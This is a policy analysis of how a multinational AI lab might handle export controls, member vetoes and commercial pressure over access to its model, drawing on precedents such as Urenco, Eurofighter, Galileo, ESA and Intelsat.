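The November rule relies mainly on ownership. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Large" means more than 12 million points on the official scale of chip performance, summed over linked data centres. That equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, and the strictest chip controls generally begin at a score of 4,800. The rule would cover a French subsidiary of a Chinese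 company even if the chips and all its staff were in France.

This avoids the old argument about remote use. BIS attached the condition to the chip itself, so it didn't have to declare that renting a chip over a network is an export. The condition also lasts after delivery, so a data centre that later starts serving such customers may then need an export licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

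Ownership is harder to establish than an address, and a company can hide it behind layers of holding companies or move its headquarters. The American government has hesitated over how far to pursue ownership. A separate rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates has been on hold since November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause to January 2027. The test is also of little use for a university or a ministry, which has no parent company.

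The Diffusion Rule's favoured list, the G7's idea of trusted partners and MacAskill's "good standing" all depend on a judgement about the user's government. This is quick to apply, since staff only have to check a list, but it punishes people for what their governments do. The judgement can also change with an election. The fifteen countries with Mythos access had presumably counted as friendly, but that didn't help them in June.

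A joint lab will probably need to combine these tests. For its own staff, employer is a better test than nationality, provided the lab vets everyone who can access the weights. The US government moved towards this approach on 26 June, when it restored access for the listed organisations' foreign employees. For companies, the lab should check the parent as well as the local office, and for public bodies it has little choice but to go by the state they belong to. The host country has to accept whatever definitions the members choose. Otherwise, its law will still treat a German scientist as a foreigner, despite their status as a member's citizen under the founding agreement.

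### A joint lab on one member's soil

MacAskill's project would put the United States in the strongest position, with a simple majority of the votes, so export controls would add little to its power to refuse new customers. They would, however, threaten access that the treaty has already promised. If the project contracted an American company to develop the model, the Commerce Secretary could send that company a letter like the one of 12 June without the US representative having to call a vote. British or Japanese users would then lose access to the model, even though their governments had helped found the project. States in good standing would have even less protection.

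MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders could violate US export controls, because sending the parts abroad could be treated as exporting the weights. The other founders would want written permission from the US government before training began, since they would have little leverage to get it once the finished model was in an American data centre.

In the CERN design, the host would be one of about thirty countries but could block a decision that all the others supported. American police could not directly reach a lab in Europe, but its chips would still connect it to American law. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS applied entry 4E091 to weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to US rules, reasoning that these weights were a product of American technology. A European lab that trained a model with European money and staff could therefore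 still have needed US permission to share it.

If the rule had been in force, it would have divided the members of the European projects. The favoured list included five of the seven countries behind EFAI but left out Poland and Luxembourg. Of the countries in the larger CERN plan, it left out Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members. A lab with headquarters in Paris could have put the weights in its Warsaw office, but giving them to a Polish university would have required an export licence that BIS would normally have refused. The threshold would also have conflicted with MacAskill's treaty, whose training limit for states in good standing is ten times higher.

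BIS has now deleted that control, but American jurisdiction over the chips remains. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide reach of the provision covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A joint lab in France that sold a Chinese-owned company a large amount of computing time would have to consider the new limit. Its lawyers would also have to decide whether selling answers from a model run on the lab's chips counts as providing computing power. The rule also requires an export licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American companies that report them. If the lab opened a data centre in Singapore to serve Asian customers, it would need a licence for the chips, whereas an American competitor would only have to report them.

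### Limiting one member's veto

Nobody has tried to protect a jointly built AI model from its members' export laws, so any assessment of possible remedies has to rely on American export rules and the ordinary practice of international organisations.

In the founding treaty, members could promise not to apply their export controls to transfers that the governing body has approved, including the routine release of weights to staff from other member states. This would address the problem directly and bind future ministers as well as present ones, but it is the hardest option to obtain. In the United States, the exemption would need the force of law, because a president's promise can't set aside a statute. Even then, a later act of Congress could override it. A government that believes a model is about to help an enemy will not want to wait for its partners' consent, and most of its partners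 would probably want the same freedom.

So an absolute exemption is unlikely, and one that members can suspend in an emergency is more realistic. A member could stop a transfer immediately on security grounds, but it would have to show the other members its evidence within days, and the stop would end after a fixed period unless the governing body confirmed it. A three-week limit would have covered the whole June episode. The clause would not have kept Fable running, but allied governments would have seen the evidence and known when the ban was due to end. The lab's contracts with outsiders would need a matching clause so that customers knew how long a stop could last.

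A standing export licence is easier to arrange. The host's export authority would approve a whole class of transfers in advance, such as any use by lab staff or any API sale to companies that pass an agreed ownership check. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for favoured countries, which includes security conditions and protection for foreign employees, is a good model for the text. BIS could grant such a licence without a treaty. But a government office can usually withdraw what it has granted, and the US government abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. The 30 June settlement with Anthropic is just as fragile, since it lasts only as long as the Commerce Secretary is satisfied. The other members should therefore insist on written reasons and a notice period for any withdrawal, preferably in the treaty.

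Legal immunity would give a joint lab only partial protection from national export controls. Host countries commonly agree that courts can't try an international organisation and that police can't search its offices without consent. A lab with that status could refuse to obey a letter like Lutnick's, and officials could not seize its servers without consent. But they could send letters to the cloud company that sells the lab's API, the supplier of its chips and the contractor that maintains its machines, all of which would remain ordinary companies subject to ordinary penalties. Immunity would do least for MacAskill's project, where a private company would build the model. It would also make a lab harder to hold responsible for losing the weights through carelessness, because no court could try it.

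If the model ran in several member states, data centres elsewhere could keep serving customers after the host shut down its own. This is the only remedy that doesn't rely on the host keeping a promise, although the host must allow the weights to be exported once at the start. Re-export rules would still legally apply to any copies under American jurisdiction. A company with business in the United States would probably obey them, but a public data centre owned by another member state might not. Using more sites would also weaken security, since thieves would have more places to attack and more staff to bribe.

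If the encrypted weights are split among the founders, they must also choose how many parts are needed to unlock the model. If there were nine founders and all nine parts were needed, any one founder could block the model by withholding its part. If any five parts were enough, it would take five founders to unlock the model and five to block it, so no single government could do either. That would suit a project whose members want to decide by majority. However, the split only controls who can unlock a copy. The government with power over the data centre could still cut the electricity to a running model, so the members would need at least two running copies under different governments for the split to protect their access.

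The best protection would probably combine a treaty clause allowing time-limited emergency suspensions, a standing export licence for routine transfers, and a second running copy outside the host country. The members should settle all three before they choose a site, because a government that wants to host the lab has a reason to make concessions and loses most of that reason once the data centre is built.

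## How existing multinational programmes approve transfers to outsiders

European governments have been building sensitive technology together since the 1970s, and each time they have had to decide which outsiders could have it and who could refuse a transfer. The programmes in the table have to make these decisions about machines, signals and designs, whereas CERN's vote on Russian scientists was about people.

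| Programme | What outsiders want | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco (uranium enrichment) | Reactor fuel, or the technology that makes it | A committee of the member governments | All of them |
| Eurofighter Typhoon | Aircraft | The selling government, plus each partner that makes parts | No joint vote, but one refusal can stop a sale |
| GCAP (a planned fighter) | Aircraft and their technology | Each government, with a duty to support its partners' sales | None laid down |
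| Galileo (satellite navigation) | Its encrypted government signal | The EU, by agreement with the state concerned | Usually a qualified majority in the Council |
| European Space Agency (ESA) | Space technology | A board of member states, or a national authority, depending on who owns the technology | Left to the board's own rules |

### Enriched uranium: a veto for every government

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need a few per cent, and bombs need around 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas very fast, and machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A power company that buys enriched uranium has to keep buying it as the fuel is used up, whereas a government that gets the centrifuge designs can eventually do without the supplier.

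Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970 and published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). A Joint Committee oversees Urenco, the company that resulted from the treaty. Each government has one vote on the committee, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on any proposal to send the partners' information outside the three countries, license its use there, or export equipment or materials.

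Read literally, "materials" includes the fuel, and the treaty contains no simpler procedure for ordinary sales. But the committee writes its own rules of procedure, so it could presumably approve sales in batches. Customers inside the three countries are much better placed, because the company must use its best endeavours to fill all their orders.

The committee's best-known transfer was to the United States, where Urenco wanted to build a plant. In April 1990 the governments agreed with Washington on how to protect information during the project's first phase. The main agreement, of 24 July 1992, permitted the transfer of centrifuge technology to an American joint venture. Germany's parliament then had to approve it by law, which it did only in October 1994 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994). The agreement took effect on 1 February 1995, almost five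 years after the first one, even though the United States was a close ally that already had nuclear weapons.

The plant took much longer. Urenco's *Our history* describes a move from Louisiana to New Mexico and an investment of around $5 billion, and production began only in 2010. Local opposition in Louisiana caused much of that delay, so it would be unfair to blame the committee.

France came next, when its nuclear company, Areva, wanted centrifuges to replace an older kind of enrichment plant. Urenco and Areva set up a jointly owned firm, ETC, to develop and make centrifuges for both. The Treaty of Cardiff, published as the UK Treaty Series' *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), put ETC under the supervision of four governments, again with one vote each and decisions made unanimously. France therefore got both the centrifuges and a veto over who receives them next.

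The treaty limits how any of the four can use that position. They promised not to obstruct the building or running of plants under the treaty, and not to do anything under it that would impede the American agreement. France, although it has nuclear weapons, also accepted international inspection of any plant on its soil that uses the technology and ruled out making weapons-grade uranium for bombs there. A joint lab that admitted new members would probably want them to promise not to impede existing access agreements. Otherwise, each newcomer could reopen every deal the older members had made.

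By 2011 Urenco and Areva both planned more plants in the United States, and the five governments wrote separate rules for fuel and technology. Under the agreement in Tractatenblad's *Vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van installaties voor de verrijking van uranium* (2011), the United States may send centrifuge technology only back to the countries that supplied it. Enriched uranium may go to any country that has a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, provided that country's government gives assurances about peaceful use, security and onward transfers. The governments settled these conditions once, and the European ones don't have to vote on each shipment. This works much like a class approval, in which one vote by member states permits a whole category of later transactions.

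A unanimity rule controls only the transfers that someone requests. The three governments' vetoes did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor who had access to centrifuge designs, from taking them to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan used them to build its nuclear bomb.

### How far a condition can follow the technology

Under the 1992 agreement, the American plant's technology and what it produced "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Twenty years later, it was unclear how far down the chain of products this condition applied.

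Urenco had a contract to enrich uranium for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power company. TVA's reactors could also make tritium, a gas that increases the power of nuclear warheads. This raised the question of whether Urenco's uranium was still in peaceful use if it ran a reactor that made tritium. *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey, 2012), written by a lawyer at the research service of the US Congress, found two defensible answers.

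The restriction covers "special nuclear material" from the plant, which includes enriched uranium, and any special nuclear material made using it, such as plutonium. Tritium isn't special nuclear material. On a narrow reading, the restriction doesn't cover tritium, because the governments listed what they wanted to restrict and left it out. A broad reading allows the enriched uranium to be used only for peaceful purposes, which rules out using it to make tritium for warheads.

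Garvey saw two problems with the broad reading. If the restriction already covered every later use of the uranium, the governments had no reason to add a clause about plutonium. The broad reading might also forbid a power station running on Urenco fuel from supplying electricity to a military base. But the narrow reading conflicted with the US Department of Energy's consistent position that only American uranium enriched with American technology could be used for tritium. Garvey could not tell whether the department thought the law required this, or was following a policy or an unspoken understanding with the Europeans. The agreement provided for the governments to consult each other on the matter, but not for a court or arbitrator to settle it.

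A joint lab would face this problem with almost every licence. Suppose a licensee restricted to civilian use trains a smaller model on the licensed model's outputs, and the smaller model writes missile targeting software. A clause that covers the model and "any model trained on its outputs" would not cover the software, just as the narrow reading does not cover tritium. Extending the clause to everything the model contributes to might block harmless uses, such as planning menus for an arms company's canteen. The members would do better to name the forbidden uses, say how many steps removed from the model the ban still applies, and appoint someone to rule on doubtful cases before they issue the first licence.

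### Fighter aircraft: one partner's refusal

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each make different parts of the Eurofighter Typhoon. One of them leads each foreign sale, but the others have to license the export of their parts. Germany makes the centre fuselage, so it can stop a British-led sale by withholding a licence.

In March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on 48 more Typhoons, on top of the 72 the kingdom had already bought. That October Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and Germany halted arms exports to the kingdom, whose air force was also bombing Yemen. Germany blocked the Typhoon sale until January 2024, when its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said it would no longer oppose it. By then Saudi Arabia was shooting down missiles that the Houthis in Yemen had fired at Israel, which had changed the German government's view of the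 sale.

Turkey had a shorter wait. It announced in November 2023 that it wanted 40 Typhoons, and Germany consented in July 2025. Three months later Turkey signed a contract with Britain for 20, worth up to £8 billion.

The delays were therefore more than five years in one case and about 20 months in the other. The money lost is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the buyers would have signed without the German objection. The order Germany held up for Saudi Arabia was for 48 Typhoons, which would cost roughly £19 billion at the price Turkey agreed, though that price covers more than the aircraft themselves. Saudi Arabia might have delayed or bought elsewhere anyway. Order figures also leave out some of the harm, as arms manufacturers began to talk of "German-free" designs, which avoid German parts and so need no licence from Berlin.

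Germany had serious reasons for wanting a veto. A government that licenses the export of a fuselage is legally an arms exporter and must answer to its own parliament and courts for where the arms go. If the partner leading a sale could decide alone, Germany would have paid for a share of the aircraft but had no control over who flew it. The veto also let Germany change its mind as circumstances changed, without a treaty amendment.

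Some governments have tried to narrow such vetoes by promising in advance not to use them except in rare cases. The UK Government's *Agreement on defence export controls*, which grew out of a 2019 Franco-German deal, sets out the fullest version. A government that wants to export a jointly developed weapon must tell its partners well before formal negotiations begin. Partners may oppose the sale only in exceptional cases where it would compromise their direct interests or national security. A partner that objects must do so within two months, enter high-level talks immediately and make every effort to propose an alternative.

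For other military products, a country must normally license its parts without delay if they make up less than 20% of the finished system's value. This rule doesn't cover some of the most sensitive items, including missiles, combat aircraft engines and complete airframes.

The agreement sets a deadline for objecting but none for the talks that follow. It does not specify whether a partner that stays silent for two months has consented, or who decides whether a threat to national security is real. Germany would have had difficulty arguing that the murder of a Saudi journalist threatened its own security, but it could have relied on the agreement's reference to the parties' international commitments on arms exports. A determined government could probably still block a sale, though it would have to do so early and give a reason.

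Britain, Italy and Japan made a looser promise in their 2023 treaty on the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which should deliver a new fighter in the mid-2030s. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits each government to support a partner's exports "to the maximum extent possible", subject to its own laws and national security. If one of them has concerns about a buyer, the three must start high-level consultations without undue delay. The treaty sets no deadline, provides for no vote, and offers no arbitration if governments disagree about what the promise means. It leaves the details of a common export mechanism to a later arrangement. Japan could not permit such sales until it loosened its arms export rules in March 2024.

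Joining GCAP is harder than buying its aircraft. The agency that runs GCAP must ask its Steering Committee for direction even when an outside government only wants information. All three members must agree before the agency can negotiate with a candidate, and again before the candidate can join. The stricter process for joining is sensible because a new member, unlike a customer, gets a say in every later decision.

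### Galileo: two signals and a former member

Anyone in any country can use the open signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, on a phone, free of charge and without approval. Galileo also has an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), for armed forces, police and other government users. It is designed to keep working when someone tries to jam or fake it. Receivers need secret keys, so the EU can control who uses it.

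Under an EU decision of 2011, a non-EU state needs two agreements to use PRS, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access. The Council, where the member governments vote, normally approves such agreements by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. One government usually can't block access alone, as it could in Urenco.

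Britain's vote to leave the EU meant that it would become an outsider under these rules. It had helped pay for Galileo, its companies had built important parts of the satellites, and it had been a member state when the EU adopted the PRS decision. In the 2018 negotiations, the European Commission was willing to discuss British use of the PRS signal but refused to let Britain or its companies work on the security-sensitive parts after Brexit. The British government replied that its armed forces couldn't depend on a system whose security Britain had no role in. It withdrew its request and set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, which it abandoned in 2020.

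The Commission's distinction between using an encrypted signal and helping to build the encryption would suit a joint lab. A country that uses the signal learns where its ships are, but a country that helps build the encryption may learn how to defeat the whole system. A former member of a joint lab could reasonably keep API access but lose access to the weights and the security design.

A member that leaves a joint lab still knows what it learned there, and treaties can only oblige it to keep it secret. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a government can leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, and the members must arrange for the peaceful-use and secrecy obligations to continue afterwards. GCAP's treaty similarly requires a departing member to keep protecting classified information. If a joint lab had given each member a full copy of the weights, it would have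 to rely almost entirely on such obligations after a member left.

### Space technology: the owner determines who decides

ESA's founding treaty, in the UK Treaty Series as *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1981), requires the agency to publish its scientific results or make them widely available. The ESA Council, where each member state has one vote, adopts the rules for transferring technology outside the membership by a two-thirds majority of all member states. It doesn't then have to vote on each transfer.

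At the European Space Agency (ESA), a Technology Transfer Board of member states' representatives reviews transfers of technology to outsiders. Under ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014), the board must authorise any such transfer if ESA owns the technology. If a contractor owns it, the board must issue a recommendation before the transfer goes ahead, but the contractor's national government makes the decision.

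Suppose an Italian company has developed a sensor under an ESA contract and wants to sell the design to a Brazilian firm. The company and ESA fill in a standard form stating the destination, the intended use and the programme that produced the technology. The board's members receive the form in confidence and, according to ESA, meet only to discuss controversial cases. The board then sends its view to the Italian export authority, which does not have to follow it.

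The board must consider whether the transfer fits ESA's peaceful purposes and its members' export laws. It also weighs what Europe might get in return, whether to restrict re-export, and how the transfer would affect the competitiveness of European industry. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments in a joint lab would favour their own companies, and ESA's rules make industrial advantage an official reason to refuse a transfer. An openly stated commercial motive may be easier to challenge than one that a government presents as a security concern. Because the board's work is confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how often such reasons have prevailed.

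ESA normally leaves ownership of a technology with the contractor that created it, reasoning that the creator is best placed to exploit it. The members therefore pay for a lot of technology that their board can only give advice about. ESA can ask to own the rights to some software that runs space missions, but it must ask when it invites companies to bid.

A joint lab that copied these rules unchanged could leave its members unable to block transfers of the model. In MacAskill's design, private companies develop the model under contract. If the contractor owned the weights, as under ESA's usual rule, a board of member states could only recommend against sending them abroad, and the company's home government (the US government, for an American company) would decide. The members would need to secure ownership, or a contractual right to refuse transfers, before they chose the company.

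### Vetoes, votes and promises compared

Apart from the fighter programmes, all of these programmes share what their technology produces more freely than the technology itself. Reactor fuel goes to many countries that could never get the centrifuges, anyone can use Galileo's open signal, and ESA publishes its science. A joint lab could likewise sell the model's answers widely while guarding the weights. This would reveal more of the underlying technology than Urenco's sales do, because customers can distill a model by training another one on its answers, but they can't learn to build a centrifuge from reactor fuel.

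The choice between a veto and a vote depends heavily on the number of members. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a particular transfer. Three governments would all agree about 86% of the time, nine about 63%, and thirty only 21%. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but unanimity gets harder as a group grows. Unanimity was workable for Urenco's founders because there were only three of them. If a lab with roughly thirty members, as in the CERN design, required unanimity, it would find it very difficult to approve anything controversial, and one member could hold up an uncontroversial request to win a concession on something else.

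A two-thirds vote removes that power, but a government that loses the vote may still have to answer at home for the result. Ministers may accept this more readily when the vote sets a general rule, as in ESA's Council, than when it approves sending a particular weapon to a particular war. The losing government may also use its export law to regain the veto it gave up, which is why ESA's rules deliberately leave national controls alone.

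A prior promise not to block transfers is attractive because it reserves the veto for serious cases and requires the objecting partner to justify blocking one. It suits partners who broadly agree on foreign policy and mainly want to avoid surprises. Germany and Britain disagreed about whether Saudi Arabia was an acceptable recipient, so a deadline for objections would not have resolved their dispute.

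Urenco provides the strongest case for keeping a veto. If the partners refuse a transfer, they lose a sale but can still agree to it later, whereas approving it may permanently put bomb-making technology in another country. When a mistake would be both terrible and irreversible, a veto may be justified even if it blocks some safe requests. This argument applies well to sharing the weights of a dangerous model, but it is much weaker for adding a paying customer to a service the lab can switch off.

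### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft suppliers keep leverage over their customers long after the sale. A fighter needs spare parts, software updates and new missiles, so a country that quarrels with the manufacturer gradually loses the use of its fleet. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and spent the following decades struggling to keep them flying with smuggled and home-made parts. Model weights need no such support, so a state that holds an unencrypted copy can run the model for as long as it has suitable chips. The model will fall behind newer ones, but its performance will not degrade with age.

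Weights also can't be usefully counted. Inspectors can measure a plant's uranium and compare the total with its records, and they would notice if a squadron of Typhoons were missing. A licensee that copies a file of weights still has the original, so finding the original in place doesn't show whether other copies exist. Many conditions in these treaties, such as bans on re-export, depend on someone being able to notice a breach. For weights, inspectors would have to monitor the machines and people with access to the weights. The closest parallel in these programmes is the centrifuge design that Khan took, because Urenco still had the design after he left.

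Each Eurofighter partner could also hold up a sale by withholding a part the aircraft can't fly without, such as the fuselage section built in Germany. A joint lab's members would lack this control. One member may have paid for the chips, another supplied the data and a third sent its best engineers, but once training is over none of them can remove its contribution or withhold it from a customer. The member that holds the working copy can send it anywhere. If the others want a veto, they have to create one, through the treaty or by splitting the keys to the encrypted weights. The 20% rule for small contributions would also make little sense for a model, because a member that paid for a twentieth of it could suffer as much as any other from its misuse.

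API access, by contrast, is easier to withdraw than an aircraft. A joint lab can close an account within minutes, though the customer keeps what it has already learned. Britain can't recall a Typhoon from a Saudi air base, so its partners have good reason to argue before delivery. The nearest equivalent to API access is PRS, whose users depend on keys that the EU can stop supplying. Putting every API customer through a procedure designed for fighter aircraft would delay many harmless users to prevent mistaken approvals that the lab could later revoke.

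Delay also matters more for an AI model than for a fighter, because a Typhoon delivered five years late is still useful, while few customers would want a five-year-old model. Open models typically trail the frontier by half a year, and even the two months that the defence export agreement allows for an objection would take up a third of that time.

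## Commercial pressure on access decisions

The lab also loses money when the members delay or refuse a sale. A frontier lab needs a lot of money for each new model, so the members will find it hard to judge a paying outsider's request on safety and foreign policy alone. The best evidence on this comes from private labs and from Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill bases his design.

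### What a frontier lab costs

In his Forethought proposal, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. He wants the proposed project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, but acknowledges that even $1 trillion might be politically difficult.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, costs a project for a coalition of democracies without the United States. His informed guess is about $500 billion over four years:

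| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping voters and host regions on side, for instance with energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use while the data centres are being built | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early work | $3 billion |

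In a June interview with Tom Reed (2026), Leicht expected the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would make it roughly $600 billion by December.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) finds that countries outside the United States and China could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American technology companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, far more than the CERN blueprint's €30–35 billion.

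Even a very successful lab earns much less than the $125 billion a year in Leicht's budget. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and told investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second. Leicht's budget is nearly three times that second-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Anthropic also expected its first operating profit, about $559 million or roughly 5% of sales, and then a return to losses later in the year.

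Leicht assumes that national treasuries would bear most of the initial cost. He also told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, partly because the project has no business case for where it would sell the model. Paying customers would remove that objection. The first would be the coalition's own governments and companies with high security needs, and Leicht thinks members might have to use protectionist measures to get other domestic companies to switch. Selling to customers abroad would spread the cost further.

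But selling a model also takes chips. Leicht's estimate is as low as it is partly because his project would serve few users in its early years. A lab that sold API access around the world would need many more chips to answer questions, and when chips ran short it would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

### How Intelsat's members paid and were paid

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built a global satellite network alone but chose a joint one, largely to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. A 1962 law created COMSAT, a private company half owned by telecommunications carriers and half by the public, to build the system with other countries. In 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that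 formed Intelsat.

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies if those companies matched others on price and quality. Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic, so the United States started with about 60% of the votes. COMSAT managed the system and used competitive bidding to hire other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

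COMSAT was in an awkward position because it managed the system for everyone and also held the American share. Permanent agreements, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, moved management to Intelsat's own staff after a six-year transition. During the transition, COMSAT's contract paid its costs plus a fixed fee, so as manager it earned nothing extra by signing up another customer.

The permanent agreements also tied each investor's capital contribution more closely to its use of the system. Each government either invested directly or named a telecommunications company to do so. The operating agreement, in a copy published by the Government of Malta, set each investor's share equal to its percentage of all the investors' use, with a minimum of 0.05%. The shares were adjusted every year, so a country whose traffic grew had to put in more capital. Charges had to cover running costs, repay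 the capital and pay investors a return. Intelsat's board had to keep that return as close as possible to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk. These rules barred the owners from taking monopoly profits, although Intelsat was close to a monopoly in its early years.

### What non-members could buy from Intelsat

A telephone company in a non-member country could apply to Intelsat directly for satellite capacity and for approval of its ground station. Under the main treaty, published as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), it paid the same rate as a member for the same type of use. Several bodies shared the decisions:

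| Body | Who voted | Decisions affecting outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member governments, one vote each | Formal relations with non-member states; specialised uses of the satellites |
| Meeting of Signatories | All investors, one vote each | General rules on charges, capacity and ground stations |
| Board of Governors | Larger investors and groups of smaller ones, with votes weighted by use | Terms of access for non-members, within the general rules |
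| COMSAT, later Intelsat's staff | Nobody | Handing out capacity as the board had determined |

Member governments therefore didn't vote on each foreign telephone company, but they did vote on specialised services, such as satellite navigation. The treaty barred Intelsat from supplying these services for military purposes.

Non-members paid the same rate as members but still got a worse deal. Only members recovered part of what they paid, through the return on their capital. Intelsat could also share inventions and technical information with its investors and others in member countries, without charge if they used them for the system, but non-members had no such right.

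Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival, treated outsiders differently. Its agreement, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), distributed channels among members according to need and allowed Intersputnik to lease any surplus to others. The difference would matter to a joint lab short of chips, because an outsider with a right to the members' price but no right to capacity might find none left to buy.

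### Why the members gave up Intelsat

Intelsat began to face competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The treaty required any member planning a separate international system to consult the Assembly, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and the equal-rate rule required the same cuts in poor countries, where it could have charged far more. Forethought gives this as one reason why developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. The other was the end of the Cold War, which left the United States with less to gain from winning over developing countries. In 2001 the members privatised the business.

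Equal prices lasted while the largest member had a political reason to support them. If a joint lab promises poor countries equal terms, the promise will probably weaken when the lab's richest members lose interest in it, unless the treaty makes the terms difficult to change.

### Members who expect a return

Unlike Intelsat's design, MacAskill's fixes each founder's equity instead of tying it to use, and it sets no limit on profits. Members and companies that bought equity would each receive a share of the profits, and 10% of the equity would go to states in good standing. All of them would gain from higher sales.

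Commercial pressure favours API sales and commercial licences over open release, since few people will pay for a model they can download. Leicht makes a similar point about American labs in the Reed interview, published by 80,000 Hours. Their revenue depends on selling exclusive frontier models, so they would be unlikely to welcome a plan in which an open model undercut them after four months. Profits wouldn't end the pressure because, as Silicon Continent argues, labs have an incentive to put every dollar into the next training run. MacAskill would sell part of the equity in stages to finance successive runs, so his project would need to persuade investors again before each run.

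### A developer with its own customers

A company that develops the model under contract will want the right to sell it, which favours a broad commercial licence. Such rights can last a long time. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

If the contractor also sells its own model, it may want the joint lab to sell very little, or at least nothing to its competitors. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, according to Leicht. A contractor could press the joint lab to adopt the same rule and describe it as a safety measure. It might also be tempted to move chips or its best engineers to more profitable work. The temptation could be large, since xAI, which develops its own models, rents a computing cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

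### Companies at home

A German carmaker in a member state gains if its Korean competitor can't use the joint lab's model, or has to pay more for it. Companies in this position will favour exclusion, surcharges for foreigners and exclusive licences.

Leicht suggests offering established industries contracts for exclusive access and specially adapted models in exchange for contributions. Countries outside the coalition could also pay for guaranteed access "one rung below" the members, without full voting rights. These lesser terms may be fair, since those countries would take less of the risk. But companies that had contributed in return for exclusivity would have a reason to keep everyone else's access limited.

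Commercial advantage can also be hard to distinguish from security. For four days in June 2026, listed American organisations could use Mythos 5 while their foreign competitors could not. The US government cited security as its reason. The restriction also gave the American companies an advantage, though there is no evidence that they asked for one.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

Outsiders will threaten to buy from someone else unless they get lower prices, guaranteed supply and local copies. If they are refused, many will choose open models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. A small difference in quality may matter less to them than a price they can afford and a service nobody will cut off.

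After the June ban, *Fable in Shackles*, a commentary aimed partly at investors, predicted that foreign customers, including some American allies, would try to depend less on American AI. The online essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that governments should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and, if Washington denies them frontier AI, be willing to turn to China and reconsider sending chips to the United States.

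Such threats are harder to carry out than to make. A country that hosts American troops is unlikely to change sides over an API contract. Its companies can switch suppliers much more easily, provided another supplier offers a model that is nearly as good.

### When exclusion pays

How much an outsider loses by using another model depends on the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium".

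Suppose a foreign engineering firm gets $100 worth of work a day from a free model, after paying for computing power, and could get $105 worth from the joint lab's model. If the members exclude the firm, it loses at most $5 a day. The lab loses a customer, and the members gain almost no security or advantage. If the lab's model could do $300 worth of work a day, exclusion would cost the firm up to $200 a day, and its competitors in the member states would have a significant lead.

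But the lab could also have charged the firm up to $200 a day. Exclusion therefore has the most effect when the lab gives up the most revenue. It is worthwhile only if the members value the lead, or the harm they avoid, more than the money they give up. That is plausible when the excluded user is a hostile state's intelligence service, but much less so when it is a friendly country's bank.

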